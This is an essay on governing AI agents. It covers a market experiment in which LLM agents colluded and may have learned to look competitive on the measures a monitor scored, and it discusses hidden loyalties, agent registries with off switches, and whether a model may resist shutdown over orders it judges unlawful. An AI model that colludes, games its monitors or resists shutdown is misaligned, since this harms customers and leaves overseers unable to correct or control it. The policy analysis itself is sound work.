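The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so variety did not protect customers here. Drexler's argument for variety concerns larger groups in which some members gain by exposing the others, whereas neither firm in this market gained by exposing the other.

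The penalties worked through constant use. The monitoring system imposed 427 fines, and 81 of its 90 trials included at least one warning or penalty. A bigger doubt is that the monitor watched for the same things the researchers scored, which were how far each firm specialised and how concentrated production was. The agents may partly have learned to look competitive on those measures. Total profits fell by 16%, but some of that fall may reflect the fines, so it does not show how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents could learn to get round fixed limits, and that a market of two firms leaves out a great deal. With only two firms, suspending one also gives the other a temporary monopoly.

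The researchers wrote the rules in this experiment, but a government or a company would write them in a real market. Publishing the rules would expose an unfair one but would not prevent it.

### What exists so far

Parts of these schemes already work within particular services. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for portable digital identities are mature. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets AI agents make purchases and lets the shop and the banks see that an agent is buying.

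No widely trusted body issues identities to agents in general. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for secure websites by automatically issuing free certificates. Cancelling an identity is also hard, because everyone who might rely on it has to find out that it's no longer valid.

Nobody can monitor an entire open population of agents or halt agents across many platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator who tried to halt them would have legal protection. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. The governance graph has so far worked only in simulation. Because these measures are unfinished, governments can still choose who will control their central parts, though Reid and colleagues warn that adding those parts will become much harder once large numbers of agents depend on other arrangements.

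### Checks on the people in command

Proposals against power concentration try to ensure that no small group can command strong AI alone. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends several.

One safeguard is shared access. If only a president's office has the best model for strategy and hacking, legislators and courts cannot match the office or even judge what the model can do. A developer could give them access to the same model without publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a copy. A developer that keeps the weights can still cut off a user whose agents cause harm, but it can also cut off a user it dislikes.

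Developers could also publish the rules their models are meant to follow, including whose orders take priority and what the models should refuse to do no matter who asks. Outsiders could then test whether the models follow those rules. Auditors would search for hidden loyalties by examining the model, its training data and its training code.

Some of the rules could require a model to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do. This need not conflict with keeping agents under control, because a model can decline a task and still let people switch it off. The two do conflict if a model is allowed to resist shutdown whenever it judges an order unlawful, because a group of agents with mistaken beliefs could then resist shutdown by anyone. Requiring models to accept shutdown reduces this risk but gives less protection against a ruler, who can switch off a model that refuses and install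 one that obeys.

Forethought therefore also recommends limiting what any one person controls. It says that no official should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy their systems from several suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's products would then affect only part of an army. But the army would have more suppliers to inspect, and an intruder would have more ways to break in.

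### One registry under two governments

Suppose a country requires every AI agent to be listed in a national registry, with its owner's name and a code that disables it. Banks, websites and computing companies must turn away unregistered agents, because otherwise the owner of a harmful group of agents could leave them unregistered.

At first an accountable regulator runs the registry. One night, agents belonging to 3,000 owners start breaking into hospital networks, and each owner can see only its own agents. The regulator notices that the attacking agents all run on the same version of one model, disables every agent that uses it, and tells the owners why. A court reviews the decision the next day, and owners whose agents did nothing wrong get them back with compensation. Without the registry, the regulator would have had to find all 3,000 owners and persuade each one to shut down its agents.

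Then a government determined to stay in power wins an election. It appoints a loyal supporter to run the registry. The opposition uses agents to contact voters, newspapers use them to search public records, and a trade union uses them to keep its accounts. The registry already lists all these agents and their owners. A week before the next election, the new head disables them, citing suspicious traffic. The government doesn't need police to raid any offices, so no officer has the chance to refuse. A court may rule for the opposition, but only after the election.

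The registry would also control honest people better than it controlled dangerous agents. Law-abiding owners would register, but agents running on stolen computers might use stolen identities or avoid services that check for registration. Tomašev and colleagues warn that either powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture central safeguards like this and use them as a weapon.

Dividing the authority among several officials would help. Suppose each official has a 10% chance of going along with an abusive order, and a separate 10% chance of failing to approve a shutdown that the country needs, perhaps because nobody can reach them. If the officials act independently, the chance of each failure depends on how many of them must agree.

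| Officials who must agree | Chance that an abusive shutdown succeeds | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only official | 10% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three out of five officials to agree makes both errors less likely than leaving the decision to one person, so protecting people from swarms does not always have to make them less safe from rulers. But this works only if the officials are independent. If the government appoints five people who will do as it says, dividing the decision among them achieves nothing. Courts, the legislature and the opposition would each need to choose some of the officials.

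Five officials may also take too long to decide. A single official could be allowed to pause agents for 24 hours, with three needed to extend the pause. That would limit most abuse to a day, although a government might need only a pause on election day. The law could forbid repeated pauses and require a judge's approval to pause the agents of a party or newspaper.

### When nobody holds the switch

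People can avoid such a registry by using open models. A newspaper that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the government pressures the company that made it. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI could end its own agents' runs, but it could not have stopped copies on other people's machines.

Variety among models has a similar drawback. The regulator in the example found the cause quickly because every harmful agent ran on the same version of a model. If the agents had run on 40 models altered by their owners, the regulator would have had no common feature to search for. But so many agents would also have been less likely to fail in the same way at once, so variety might prevent some of the emergencies that it makes harder to handle.

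A country could get some of the benefit of a registry without a universal off switch. Each computing company can already stop agents on its own machines. A regulator could warn all of them about a dangerous group and leave each to act, under a court order if necessary. This would be slower, and a few companies might refuse, but a government would need many companies to cooperate before it could silence an opponent. Reid and colleagues point out that operators lack a forum for acting together and legal cover for doing so. Legislators could provide these without giving anyone control over every agent.

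### Measures that help with both

Independent auditors can look for secret cooperation among agents and for orders that would give an executive improper control. To do either, they need access to the company's internal systems, the right to publish what they find, and an income that does not depend on pleasing the company.

A tamper-evident log can help guard against both dangers. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone with the only copy could still rebuild the whole chain, but if a court, an auditor and the company each keep a copy of the codes, any of them can detect the change, whether agents or managers made it. The full records might contain private messages, so sharing them widely would help surveillance. The parties could hold the codes while a court decides who may read the contents.

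Clear liability gives operators a reason to watch their agents. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm responsible as a single entity even when no single employee is to blame. They also suggest requiring insurance, which would cost more or be unavailable for owners with poor controls. When many agents contribute to a harm but none decisively, a law could make every operator pay into a common fund, though careful operators would then pay for harm caused by careless ones. Liability works against officials only while courts are independent.

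### What governments and companies did in 2026

Outside evaluators have gained more access to AI companies since the July incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and stands to gain from such work, but the argument is sound, because a test shortly before release cannot show what copies of an unreleased model do inside the company.

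In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access broadly similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

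OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

These arrangements mainly address AI that escapes its developer's control. They could also uncover a hidden loyalty or an executive's private use of a model, if evaluators may look for such things. But the arrangement at Anthropic allows customer data to be redacted, which might prevent METR from publishing what it learned about a government's use of Claude. The companies invited the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangements. A company cannot withdraw from Illinois's audit law as it could from a pledge.

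The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: the companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by that January date.

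The accord targets models that hack or enter systems unexpectedly, as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks, so it addresses loss of control and misuse by criminals. The board committee may restrain a chief executive, but nothing in the four layers limits what a government may do with AI that obeys it.

In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine leading models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration kept its rules private, and smaller AI companies objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, published a coalition letter arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. This is a smaller version of the registry problem. Officials who examine models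 can find dangerous ones, but if nobody outside government can see the standard, they can also favour a friendly company or put pressure on a critical one.

Existing law may provide some of the protection needed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts reports that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. According to Crowell & Moring, the task force's first report is due 120 days after the 4 October announcement, or about the start of February 2027. If these laws apply, they would give companies a stronger reason to prevent another swarm than the accord does. They would do less against misuse by the state, because the officials who enforce them belong to the government they would have to restrain.
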